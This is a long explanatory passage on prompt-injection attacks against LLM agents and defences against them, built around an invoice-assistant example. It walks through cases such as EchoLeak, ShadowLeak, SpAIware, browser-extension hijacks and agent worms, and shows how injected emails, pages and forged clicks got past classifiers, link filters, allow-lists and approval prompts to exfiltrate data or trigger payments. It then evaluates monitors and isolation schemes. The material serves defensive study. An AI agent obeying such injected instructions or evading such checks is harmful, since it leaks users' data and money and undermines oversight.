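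Three safeguards should have stopped this:

| Safeguard | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier screened incoming text for injections | The email read like an ordinary request to its human recipient |
| A filter removed outside links from Copilot's replies | It missed a less common way of writing a link |
| The browser loaded images only from approved addresses | An approved Microsoft Teams service fetched the attacker's address on request |

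The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image. EchoLeak showed that a widely used product could leak data this way, but Microsoft knew of no attack on customers and fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025. Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

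A year later, the SearchLeak attack, which the Cloud Security Alliance describes, exploited the same kind of gap in Copilot. This time the approved service was Bing's image search. The attack did need one click, on a link that opened Copilot with the attacker's prompt already entered.

Requests can also come from computers that the user's company cannot monitor. In ShadowLeak, an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature find sensitive messages in a Gmail account and visit a web address containing them. OpenAI's servers made the request, so the company's own machines might have no record of it. The attack succeeded every time in the researchers' repeated tests. Willison describes another indirect route, which PromptArmor found in Google's coding tool Antigravity. An injected web page made the main agent send out credentials through a second agent that operates a browser.

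A developer who wants to block every route by which data can leave has to cover chat windows, approved services, the provider's servers and other agents. Even then, a strict list of permitted addresses can leak a little information. Dongol describes an agent, Allow-List, that may fetch only one newsletter. An injection can make it request the newsletter if a secret is 0 and the attacker's page otherwise. The monitor blocks any request for the attacker's page, but an attacker who can see whether the agent requested the newsletter learns whether the secret is 0.

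### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The attacker uses the untrusted content to direct the agent to send out the private data. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft even if the model obeys every injection.

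The argument does not depend on how well a model resists attacks, but it requires the developer to know that one of the three ingredients is absent. Willison (2025) counts EchoLeak as a case of the trifecta. In that attack, the browser's rules seemed to stop data from leaving, but it could still leave through an approved service. Memory creates a similar problem, because an agent that reads no new untrusted content today may load an injection it stored last week.

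Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, covers more kinds of harm. It lets an agent have at most two of the following properties in one session:

- it processes untrusted input
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three without starting a fresh session should not work on its own. A person or another reliable check has to validate its actions.

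An attack can cause harm without revealing any secrets. Suppose an email gets an agent to change the account that receives a shop's earnings to one the attacker controls. The attacker gets the money without learning any private information. The trifecta addresses only data theft, so a developer who used it as a complete safety test would miss this attack. The Rule of Two covers it if the developer counts the shop's payment settings as a sensitive system.

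Agents that satisfy the Rule of Two can still do damage. An agent that reads public web pages and posts on a public forum has only two of the three properties, but an injection can make it publish a fraudulent notice. An agent that reads suppliers' emails and company records but cannot change or send anything can still give the bookkeeper a false account number, and the bookkeeper then pays into that account by hand. The rule is useful for finding agents that need supervision. The invoice assistant is one of these because it has all three properties, and its safety depends on how well the supervision works.

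### Authority confusion

In *AIRGuard*, Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) use the term "authority confusion" for when an agent treats content an attacker has influenced as sufficient reason for an action with side effects. This failure can lead to both stolen data and unwanted payments. For example, a document might label an outside address an "audit" service. The label can help the agent understand the document, but it doesn't authorise the agent to send company reports there.

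A model can make this mistake even if it correctly identifies the document as the source. Tracking where values came from does not fully prevent it either. A recipient's address may come from the company's own address book although nobody asked the agent to write to that person. Qin and colleagues therefore require that

the agent performs an action ⟹ the task and trusted policy justify its target and its effect

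AIRGuard is a runtime monitor that tries to enforce this. It first converts each tool call into a standard description that lists the kind of action, its target, its expected effect and the content that prompted it. It then looks for a grant of authority that covers the action. A grant records who issued it, which actions and targets it covers, and when it expires. Only a trusted source, such as the user or the organisation's policy, can issue a grant. Later steps can narrow it but never widen it.

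For sensitive actions, AIRGuard also estimates the risk, for instance by inspecting a script before it runs. If the estimate is high, AIRGuard can restrict an action even when a grant covers it, but a low estimate doesn't replace a missing grant. The monitor can allow the action, run it in a sandbox, block it or ask the user. It also keeps a history of actions to catch dangerous sequences, such as reading a secret and then opening a network connection.

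The group tested AIRGuard on two benchmarks. AgentTrap has 91 attacks, which use skills and helper files, and 50 harmless tasks. DTAP-150 has 100 malicious tasks, half of them direct requests, and 50 harmless ones. These are averages over two Claude and two GPT models:

| Defence | AgentTrap, attack success | AgentTrap, harmless tasks completed | DTAP-150, attack success | DTAP-150, harmless tasks completed |
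|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 91.0% | 18.5% | 90.0% |
| ARGUS | 14.0% | 88.2% | 4.0% | 57.0% |
| MELON | 20.4% | 92.0% | 5.8% | 46.5% |
| AIRGuard | 6.9% | 88.0% | 3.5% | 75.3% |

ARGUS checks whether trustworthy evidence supports each decision. On AgentTrap, ARGUS and AIRGuard had identical attack success rates with the two Claude models, so AIRGuard's advantage there comes entirely from the GPT models. On DTAP-150, the two defences stopped similar shares of attacks, but AIRGuard blocked much less legitimate work.

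Most of AIRGuard's protection comes from enforcing its policy, but enforcement also reduces how many harmless tasks the model completes. When the policy was in GPT-5.4-mini's prompt but not enforced, the attack success rate on DTAP-150 fell only from 22% to 17%, and the model completed as many harmless tasks as before. With enforcement, the attack success rate fell to 4%, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 86% to 75%.

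Some attacks failed because AIRGuard also stopped the agent from doing its task. In one AgentTrap case, a script for adding a slide to a presentation also inserted a hidden note. The agent had permission to read, write and reply, but not to run programs, so AIRGuard blocked the script and the agent reported that it could not finish. Of the 17 AgentTrap attacks that succeeded against the GPT models despite AIRGuard, 11 got through because AIRGuard failed to recognise the decisive action as dangerous. Its protection therefore depends partly on judging risk, and an attacker who studied it might succeed more often than these prepared attacks did.

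### Permission for a tool and permission for a call

Giving the invoice assistant a payment tool allows it to make payments in general, but whether it may pay £5,000 to a particular account is a separate decision. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) calls the first decision capability gating and the second per-call authorisation. As with schema checks on tool results, checking a call's format does not show that the call is legitimate.

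Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default none of them checks the values in each tool call against a policy before running it. Developers can add such a check themselves, so the missing default does not make every application exploitable.

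To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic connected LangChain to a simulated merchant account. Instead of a hijacked model, the test used a fixed output requesting that the payout account be changed to the attacker's. LangChain made the change, and a similar test with LlamaIndex had the same result. The finding about Stripe comes only from reading the toolkit's code, and Stripe's own servers may make further checks.

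Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is ordinary code that runs between the model and the tools. A payment goes through only if

the tool is listed ∧ every restricted value is on its approved list ∧ 0 ≤ amount ≤ ceiling ∧ the call has an idempotency key

An idempotency key is an identifier that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request, so a retry does not cause a second payment. ScopeGate treats any error as a refusal. An early version of its ceiling check refused amounts above the ceiling, but it let through the special software value "not a number", because every such comparison with that value is false. The current version accepts an amount only if it is a number within the range.

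ScopeGate denied all 48 prepared attacks. In another test, a model received the reason for each refusal and revised its attack over 40 rounds, and ScopeGate denied all 29 unauthorised calls. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls. These are small tests by the tool's own designer, but the protection comes mainly from keeping the approved values where the attacker cannot change them. Mellafe Zuvic therefore insists that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly. If the invoice assistant could add suppliers to the approved list after reading their emails, an attacker could get onto the list by sending a hostile email.

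ScopeGate would not stop the overpayment in the tax example, because the supplier's account is on the approved list and £1,488 would be below a ceiling of £2,000. A ceiling on each call also does not limit the total across many calls. Preventing these errors requires a policy that compares the payment with something specific to the task, such as a purchase order and the amount already paid against it.

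Cheaper models may be more likely to make hijacked calls. Mellafe Zuvic cites tests of 27 models in which the injection presented the harmful action as part of the user's task. The 12 low-cost models attempted the unauthorised action in an average of 60% of trials, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models. Both groups had exceptions, and the figures don't measure losses because the attempts took place in a sandbox.

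### Approving a tool or approving a call

If no list can determine whether a call is right, the software can ask a person. Dongol compares two ways of asking in an agent that repeatedly reads an email, receives a reply that Alice has approved, and sends that reply. The agent's memory contains private data *s*, and an attacker's email contains an instruction to send *s*.

In Tool Approval, Alice's approval permits the next use of the sending tool, whatever the message contains. If the model follows the instructions in the email after she approves her reply but before the agent sends it, the monitor allows *s* to go to the attacker. The injected call also uses up the approval, so the monitor then blocks Alice's reply.

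In Call Approval, the approval covers only the exact message. An injected call goes through only if

*s* = the approved reply

Dongol proved that only approved replies leave the agent and that every approved reply eventually leaves. The result holds for every injection that requests a message, as long as the model does not keep obeying injections forever.

The scheme can still leak through timing. If *s* differs from the reply, the monitor blocks the injected call and the agent sends the reply at the planned step. If they are equal, the injected call sends the reply one step early and the monitor blocks the planned copy. The attacker receives the same message in both cases, but can learn whether *s* equals the reply by measuring the delay, if able to do so. This leaks much less than Tool Approval, which can reveal all of *s*. Holding approved messages and releasing them at fixed times would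 hide the difference, provided both possible sending steps came before the same release.

Call Approval also assumes that Alice reads what she approves. In the WhatsApp attack, the approval dialog contained the stolen text, but the user had to scroll to see it. Habit is another problem, since Claude Code's users paid less attention to its approval prompts as they saw more of them. Developers are also asking for approval less often. Willison notes that Anthropic has made auto mode the default in Claude Code on several plans.

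An approval prompt is easier to judge if it includes independent evidence. For a payment, the software could show the account number from the company's supplier record beside the one in the request. The bookkeeper could then compare the two instead of deciding whether an unfamiliar number looks right.

### Forged user input

An approval protects the user only if the software can verify that the user gave it. Dongol's proofs assume that an attacker cannot write to the channels that carry trusted input. Several attacks in 2026 broke this assumption with browser extensions, small programs that add features to a web browser.

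Claude for Chrome is an extension that lets Claude act on websites where the user is signed in. It accepts commands from Anthropic's site, claude.ai. The security company LayerX found that the extension checked which site a command came from but not which script had sent it. Any other extension that could run a script on claude.ai could therefore give Claude orders. Anthropic responded by restricting such commands to nine fixed tasks.

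Another company, Manifold Security, then found that a script could start those tasks with a forged click. The Hacker News (2026) explains that browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude for Chrome did not check this. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), Anthropic's earlier fix had changed what could be requested without changing who could request it. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, calendar and latest Google document. By default, the user had to approve the task, but in "Act without asking" mode it ran immediately. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking" mode. It had reported the flaw in May, and The Hacker News confirmed that the version current in July still had it.

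The model does not confuse roles in this attack. It receives a prompt that Anthropic wrote, through the channel for user requests. The attack worked whether the extension used Opus, Sonnet or Fable. Separating the planner from untrusted content would not help, because the planner is supposed to obey the user. Labels would not help either, because the software would label the request as trusted.

Scripts can forge approvals as well. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reports a test of Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, which can run commands on the user's computer. Researchers at Forever Security found that Dispatch also accepted tasks from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai. Their script sent Claude a task to install a software package. When Claude hesitated because the package was unfamiliar,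 the script sent a reassuring message in the user's name. The approval prompts appeared on the web page the script controlled, and the script clicked "Allow" each time.

The package only opened a calculator, and the researchers know of no real attacks. Anthropic told them it would retire Dispatch. Weizman, in *ThisBash Escape*, argues that the underlying problem is broader, because a signed-in session does not prove that the user authorised a particular command. Ofonagoro (2026), in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*, reports similar attacks on other companies' products, in which extensions could manipulate agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon.

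These attackers need more access than a stranger who sends an email, because the victim must have a malicious or compromised extension. Rejecting clicks made by scripts would close the particular gap that Manifold found. For important actions, a safer design would display the exact call outside the browser, such as on the user's phone, and accept approval only there. A script on a web page could then request a payment but not approve it.

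### Drafts, spending limits and delays

Staging means the agent prepares an action and something else carries it out later. The agent might save an email as a draft for the user to send, or queue a payment until the end of the day. Qin and colleagues include staged file changes among AIRGuard's measures, but they did not measure how much these contributed.

A queue gives the bookkeeper time to compare a payment with the company's records before any money moves, but this helps only if a person or independent software makes the comparison. The queue also has to hold back every outside effect. For example, if a draft contains an image whose address includes private data, opening the draft may send the data before the user has decided anything. Dongol's proofs exclude this case by assuming that showing the user a reply does not load an image or have any other effect the attacker can see.

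Spending limits reduce the possible loss even when the software fails to detect an attack. Criminals can adapt by charging small amounts, which may be why the fake licence in Zscaler's report cost only $3. An injection can also use up an allowance that the user needs. In Dongol's agent Budget Race, the monitor permits one message per run. The injected call sends a private reset code first, so the monitor blocks the genuine reply.

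Dongol's Budget First avoids this by sending the planned message before it reads any untrusted content, so no budget remains for an injection to use. The invoice assistant can't do the same because it has to read an invoice before paying it. It could have a separate limit for each purchase order, so that one hostile invoice couldn't use up the money meant for other suppliers.

### Messages that spread between agents

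If a hostile email gets the invoice assistant to post in the company's chat that a supplier has changed banks, another agent may read the post as a colleague's statement. The assistant may also reread it later, when nothing in the text shows that it came from an outsider's email. Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that an injected email could make a mock assistant forward it to other people. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, studied messages that spread among working agents and survived between sessions.

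They tested three open-source agent frameworks, which they did not name because the maintainers were still dealing with the problem. These agents keep notes and task lists in files, read some of those files on a schedule and post in shared channels such as Slack. An attacker posts one message in a channel, and an agent saves part of it to a file. At the next scheduled run, the software loads the file into the model's context, and the agent posts a version of the message, which the next agent saves and reposts in the same way.

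The text spread from one message through chains of three agents without further human action, both within each framework and between frameworks. It could also reach agents with more powerful tools. An agent that could only edit files and send messages passed the text to one that could run commands, which then carried out the attacker's instructions.

An agent without the messaging tool could not spread the text but still stored it, while an agent that lost only its permission to write files still passed the text on. Removing both permissions stopped the attack but also kept the agent from doing its normal work.

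The experiments ran in isolated test systems and compared only two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both followed the injected text every time. Newer models may resist better. The results show that the frameworks provide a complete route for such a message, but not how far one would spread among agents in real use.

Zha and Wang's defence, RTW-A, tries to break the following chain:

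untrusted text enters a file → the model reads the file → the agent takes a high-risk action

They call the middle step re-entry. The software marks a file as tainted if its content came from outside or from a model that had already read untrusted text. It then applies the rule

the file is tainted ∧ high-risk tools are available ⟹ the model may not read the file

Ordinary code can still check the file and return a limited result, such as an error code. The software also locks the files that contain the agent's standing instructions, and it accepts new memories only in a fixed format. If the agent has to read an outside message directly, the software then removes the agent's access to high-risk tools.

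Zha and Wang proved that no attacker's text can complete the chain under these rules. If the text is in a tainted file, the software blocks either the read or the later action. If it arrives directly from outside, the software marks the model as contaminated and blocks high-risk actions. Anything the model writes in that state is tainted too, so saving the text or passing it to another agent does not remove the mark. The proof assumes that the software controls every read that could influence the model, that the marks persist, and that only a procedure outside the model can clear them.

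These rules could prevent much useful work, because high-risk actions include sending messages to outsiders and writing to trusted memory. An agent that has read a customer's email could not answer it until the outside procedure cleared the mark. Zha and Wang report that RTW-A blocked every attack they had demonstrated on one framework and did not disrupt legitimate work, but they give no figures for tasks completed or time lost. They also leave the clearing procedure to the developer. If the developer relies on a person who approves too readily, the message can start spreading again.

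## An assistant that combines all four

An agent with tools, memory, code execution and a payment account needs a defence for each, and those defences have to work together. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested defences one at a time. A value can therefore pass safely through one channel and lose its protection as it moves to the next.

### One payment, step by step

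Suppose that on 1 March the bookkeeper asks the invoice assistant to note any change to a supplier's bank details and to pay the supplier's invoice when it falls due three weeks later. That morning, an email giving a new account number arrived from the supplier's mailbox. The supplier may have sent it, or a thief may have broken into the mailbox and sent it, and the assistant cannot tell which.

The planner writes the whole plan from the bookkeeper's request, including the program that will compute the amount due. Ordinary software then runs the plan in two sessions. The first session reads the email and has no payment tool. The second starts on 22 March with an empty context and can make payments, but its planner sees only the names of stored values.

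| Step | Who can influence the value | Label | Tools available | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner writes the plan | Bookkeeper | Trusted | None yet | Accepts the plan |
| The reader extracts the account number | Whoever sent the email | Untrusted | None | Accepts only a valid account number |
| The software stores the number | Whoever sent the email | Untrusted, with a link to the email | Notes | Allows a note but no change to the supplier register |
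| Code computes that £1,240 is due | Supplier, through the invoice | Untrusted | Sandbox with the invoice and purchase order | Lets one amount out |
| The plan requests the payment | Email's sender and supplier | Untrusted | Payment | Holds the payment |
| The bookkeeper confirms the account | Bookkeeper | Approved for this payment | Payment | Allows this exact payment once |

The monitor can check the amount automatically by comparing the £1,240 with the unpaid sum on the purchase order, and the two match. It holds the payment because the supplier register still lists the old account. The approval prompt shows both account numbers, and the bookkeeper calls the supplier on the phone number in the register, not the one in the email.

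If the email also contains an instruction to pay someone else £5,000, the reader may try to follow it but can return only an account number. The worst result is a false number, which the bookkeeper's call should catch.

Splitting the work into two sessions also lets the assistant pay after reading an email, which a permanent fence would prevent. In Dongol's model, a new session clears untrusted text from the language model's context, but the plan keeps its stored values. On 22 March, the assistant can therefore still use an account number from the email, but instructions in the email can no longer reach the language model.

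### A reader's answer saved as the user's own fact

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) describes five boundaries in an agent system, such as those between the agent and its tools or between one agent and another, and traces how a failure at one spreads to the rest. Small changes to the invoice assistant can start such a chain of failures.

Suppose its memory has a category for facts about the user, and the software treats everything in it as something the bookkeeper said. The planner, which has not seen the email, saves the reader's answer there as "the account we use for this supplier". Three weeks later, the monitor finds a trusted account number and pays without asking.

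The reader had no tools, the planner read no untrusted text, and the monitor checked the label. The mistake happened when the software wrote the note and chose the label based on who requested the note instead of where the number came from. To prevent this, the software has to copy the label and source along with the value, and raise the label only after the bookkeeper confirms the number. A valid format is not enough to raise the label, because a well-formed answer can still be false, as with the temporary branches of Kravchenko and colleagues.

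Tools can also expose a memory that the software has isolated. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) examines agents that keep each user's memories separate but include private records in the arguments of their tool calls, so whoever runs the tool receives those records. The paper's attack, SPORE, uses the agent's persistent state to keep its commands active while it steers the agent towards different memories over many sessions. It extracted 80% of the records with unlimited triggers and 47% with 20. An outside service that checks bank details could collect the invoice assistant's supplier notes this way, unless the monitor also checks who may read each argument.

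### Code output that loses its label

Now suppose the program that computes the amount also writes a payment file containing the supplier's name, the account number and the sum. The software labels files by folder, and this file is in the company's own folder. The software therefore treats the account number from the email as trusted, and the monitor lets the payment through.

The sandbox has worked correctly, since the program opened no network connection and read only the files it needed. But the software has treated the sandbox as the source of the program's data.

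If the file instead kept the combined label of everything the program could read, the whole file would be untrusted, including the supplier's name from the company's register. The monitor could no longer use the name to look up the correct account. An interpreter that tracks each value separately would keep the name trusted, but it supports fewer kinds of program. The invoice assistant avoids this choice by letting the program return only the amount. The software takes the other fields, with their labels, directly from where it stored them.

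The software also has to discard any other changes the program makes, to prevent the kind of leak in Dongol's Poisoned Variable.

### Tools restored while an old email remains

A fence can fail if the software restores a tool too early, as in Dongol's agent Stale Loop. Each day this agent reads Alice's confidential report, posts it to her private workspace, then reads an email and shows it to her. The plan never involves sending anything to outsiders, but the software makes a sending tool available along with the posting tool when the agent reads a report, and withdraws both when it reads an email. On the second day, the software restores the sending tool while the first day's email is still in the context, so the model can follow instructions in that email.

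Session Loop fixes this by starting a fresh session each day, which empties the context, and by restoring the tools then instead of when the report arrives. The sending tool is therefore never available while untrusted content is in the context.

The invoice assistant would have the same weakness as Stale Loop if the bookkeeper's request on 22 March restored the payment tool in a conversation open since 1 March. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate policy against this in the agents it studied, which run one tool after another in a shared context. Summarising a long conversation may remove some old text, but the summary can preserve an injection.

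Starting a new session does not help if the software loads the injection from memory. In SpAIware, an attack that Rehberger reported in September 2024, a document or web page made ChatGPT save an instruction in its long-term memory. In later conversations, that instruction made ChatGPT send the user's messages to the attacker by including them in the address of an image it displayed.

Dongol models SpAIware as Session Loop with a memory. Each new session empties the context and restores the image tool. The software then loads the memory, but the fence does not count this as an untrusted read, so the image tool remains available. The fix is to withdraw both the image tool and the tool for saving memories whenever the software loads the memory.

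This repair has a serious drawback for an assistant that loads its memory at the start of every session, because the assistant would begin each session without those tools. The invoice assistant can keep its payment tool because its second session receives only the name of the stored account number.

### What a real product has to guarantee

Dongol's theorems apply to a working product only if it meets seven assumptions:

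| Assumption | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | A trusted interpreter runs the plan, and the model cannot skip or change a step | An ordinary agent loop, where the model chooses each call |
| Complete mediation | Every tool call and untrusted read goes through the monitor, one at a time | A browser that loads pages by itself, or parallel calls that the monitor does not put in order |
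| Mediated reads | Untrusted text enters the context only after the monitor allows the read | A browser that adds a page to the context before the check |
| Silent denials | The attacker cannot see any effect of a refused call | An automatic reply that mentions the refusal |
| Limited observation | The attacker cannot see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps | A chat window that loads an image from the attacker's server |
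| Fresh sessions | A new session removes everything the model retains from untrusted text | Memory that carries text from one session to the next |
| Trusted channels | The attacker cannot write to sources that the software trusts | A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders |

A browser can break several of these assumptions. Web pages load images and run scripts without waiting for a tool call, so text can arrive and data can leave without the monitor's approval. A malicious extension may also forge the user's commands. A product can meet more of the assumptions if a proxy holds every request until the monitor allows or blocks it. AgentDojo's test software satisfies complete mediation and mediated reads because it checks and runs every call itself.

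The theorems still hold for parallel calls if the monitor handles the calls in a definite order. Suppose the assistant simultaneously submits two payments of £1,240 for the same purchase order. If the monitor checks both before it records either, each appears to be the first, and the company pays twice. The monitor can prevent this by checking and recording each call before it considers the next.

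Cross-session memory breaks the fresh-session assumption whenever the model reads stored text from an outsider. The developer can restore the fence's protection by treating each memory load as an untrusted read. If any of the seven assumptions does not hold, a particular attack may still fail, but the proof no longer rules it out.

### Removing an ability

The company could avoid much of this engineering by giving the assistant less power or by relying more on the model. For the invoice assistant, the main choices compare as follows:

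| Approach | Best case | Lost tasks | User prompts | Policy writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the payment tool | No injection can make the assistant pay | All automatic payments | None, but the bookkeeper makes every payment | Little |
| Enforce isolation in software | Payments follow the policy even if the model obeys an injection | Some tasks whose next step depends on an email | One for each new account or unusual amount | A great deal |
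| Use a robust model with monitoring | Most attacks fail and ordinary work continues | Few, unless the monitor raises false alarms | Few | Little |

Removing the payment tool satisfies the Rule of Two if the assistant has no other way to change or send anything. However, the bookkeeper may still pay into a false account by hand.

A less drastic option is to remove only the tools that the current task doesn't need. Chen and colleagues tested this together with delimiters around outside text, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo. The attack success rate fell from 13.3% to 0.4%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell only from 80% to 77.5%. The agent also used 40% fewer tokens. Attacks designed for this combination succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the same attacks without the defence.

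The tools that remain can still do damage. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that has committed to using only search and move commands. An injection could make it find private files and move them to a public drive. Limiting the assistant to a few fixed actions would make it immune to injections in files, but developers would have to design every action, and the assistant would lose most of its ability to interpret loosely worded searches.

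### Enforcing isolation in software

Software isolation can protect payments even when the model obeys every injection, provided the labels and policies are correct and its assumptions hold. How much it reduces task completion and increases token use depends on the design. In Motwani's tests of memory, 86% of requests still finished without the user's help under enforcement. In Chen and colleagues' tests, CaMeL completed only 30% of harmless tasks and used almost five times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Wang and colleagues found that some defences of this kind stop early and become unusable for complex tasks.

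These comparisons may exaggerate the loss. As Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, they usually allow the isolated agent no human approvals but let the undefended agent act freely. Many real products already ask a person before consequential actions, so the researchers count the approvals that each design needs. For a run τ, let *v*(τ) be the number of calls that need approval under the policy. The share of *n* tasks completed with at most *k* approvals each is

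TCR@*k* = (number of completed tasks with *v*(τ) ≤ *k*) / *n*

On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked for approval before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals for the tasks it completed. Adding labels reduced this to 32, and FIDES, which also hides untrusted results, reduced it to 19. All three completed a similar share of tasks. The group's own agent, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when it plans. It completed 59% of tasks with no approvals, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for the agent that always asked. These counts assume that a person approves every legitimate call and stops every malicious one.

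Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole piece of data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of answering ten prompts to approve each call. But endorsement relabels the email as trusted, so an injection the user overlooks could also start an action. Approving the exact call is safer for payments.

Writing the policies takes work as well. *LivePI* (2026) added seven custom rules to its built-in ones to protect resources such as crypto wallets and email accounts. The defence caused little disruption in a separate test of ordinary work, but the custom rules did not cover many of the tools in that test.

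Letting a model do some of this work can weaken security. *CapLite* (2026) compares its defence with DRIFT, IPIGuard and Progent, in which a model writes material that the security checks use. Across 15 models, those three completed 35% to 41% of tasks under attack but let through between 214 and 676 attacks. CapLite let none through but completed only about 29% of tasks. CaMeL completed about as many tasks as CapLite and let through 20 of 13,935 attacks, but it used 5.5 times as many tokens.

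Isolation may also fail to improve security if it controls the wrong thing. *INFUSE* (2026) tested command-line agents and found that neither Progent nor a simplified version of CaMeL's policy check measurably reduced attack success. Progent also cut the share of useful work completed by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which this was measured. Only one defence in the comparison, which changed the model itself, brought a measurable improvement. *INFUSE* did not test the full CaMeL design, so the result applies only to these adaptations for shell commands.

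### Relying on the model and a monitor

A model that is robust to prompt injection can read an unexpected email and decide what to do next, so the assistant can still do tasks that a fixed plan would not allow. In published tests, GPT-6 Sol failed against about one in 35 indirect attacks. A second model can check the first one's proposed actions.

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the best results for such a monitor. The monitor sees the user's request and a structured history of earlier calls, but not the raw web page or email. It checks whether the tool suits the assistant's role, whether the action serves the user's goal, and whether details such as the recipient match the request. If a call fails a check, the agent gets an explanation and one chance to revise the call. The attack success rate fell to 0.65%, and utility fell by only 1.45% on average.

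The researchers tested AgentVisor against hand-written attacks, but not against attacks that an automated search had optimised to defeat it. The agent's revised call also runs without a second check. Comparing the payment with the request would help little in the invoice assistant's case, because the bookkeeper never specified an account number. The monitor would need the company's supplier register.

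Chen and colleagues' automated attacker got past each of three combinations of defences on at least one task within five attempts. The texts that succeeded often looked like ordinary data, such as changed billing details. A monitor that looks for suspicious commands is poorly suited to detecting them.

Monitoring can also reduce task completion more than AgentVisor's result suggests. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites an AgentDojo test in which a detector's false alarms reduced the share of harmless tasks GPT-4o completed from 69% to 41.5%. The paper found no earlier study of a memory defence that measured lost accuracy, extra tokens and false alarms together over repeated runs.

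### Combining the approaches

The company can use different approaches for different tasks. Suppliers rarely change banks, so strict checks on new accounts would cause few approval prompts. A robust model may be enough for summarising emails in a session with no sinks. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* argues that software isolation remains useful even when a model or a person makes some decisions, because it can replace an attacker's free text with a narrow choice.

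However, adding more defences can make the assistant worse. Chen and colleagues combined spotlighting, two filters that clean tool results, and a model that checks proposed actions. No fixed attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 5% of harmless tasks. Attacks designed for this combination succeeded 8% of the time, the same rate as for delimiters and restricted tools.

Interactions between the defences caused 30 of the 38 failures on harmless tasks. Similar conflicts occurred in smaller combinations. In one, spotlighting added marker characters to a file's number, so the file tool could not find the file. In another, the action checker blocked a correct message because it had not received the evidence for the choice of recipient. Preserving the source and position of each cleaned passage raised the four-defence agent's completion rate from 5% to 35%, still less than half the undefended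 agent's 80%.
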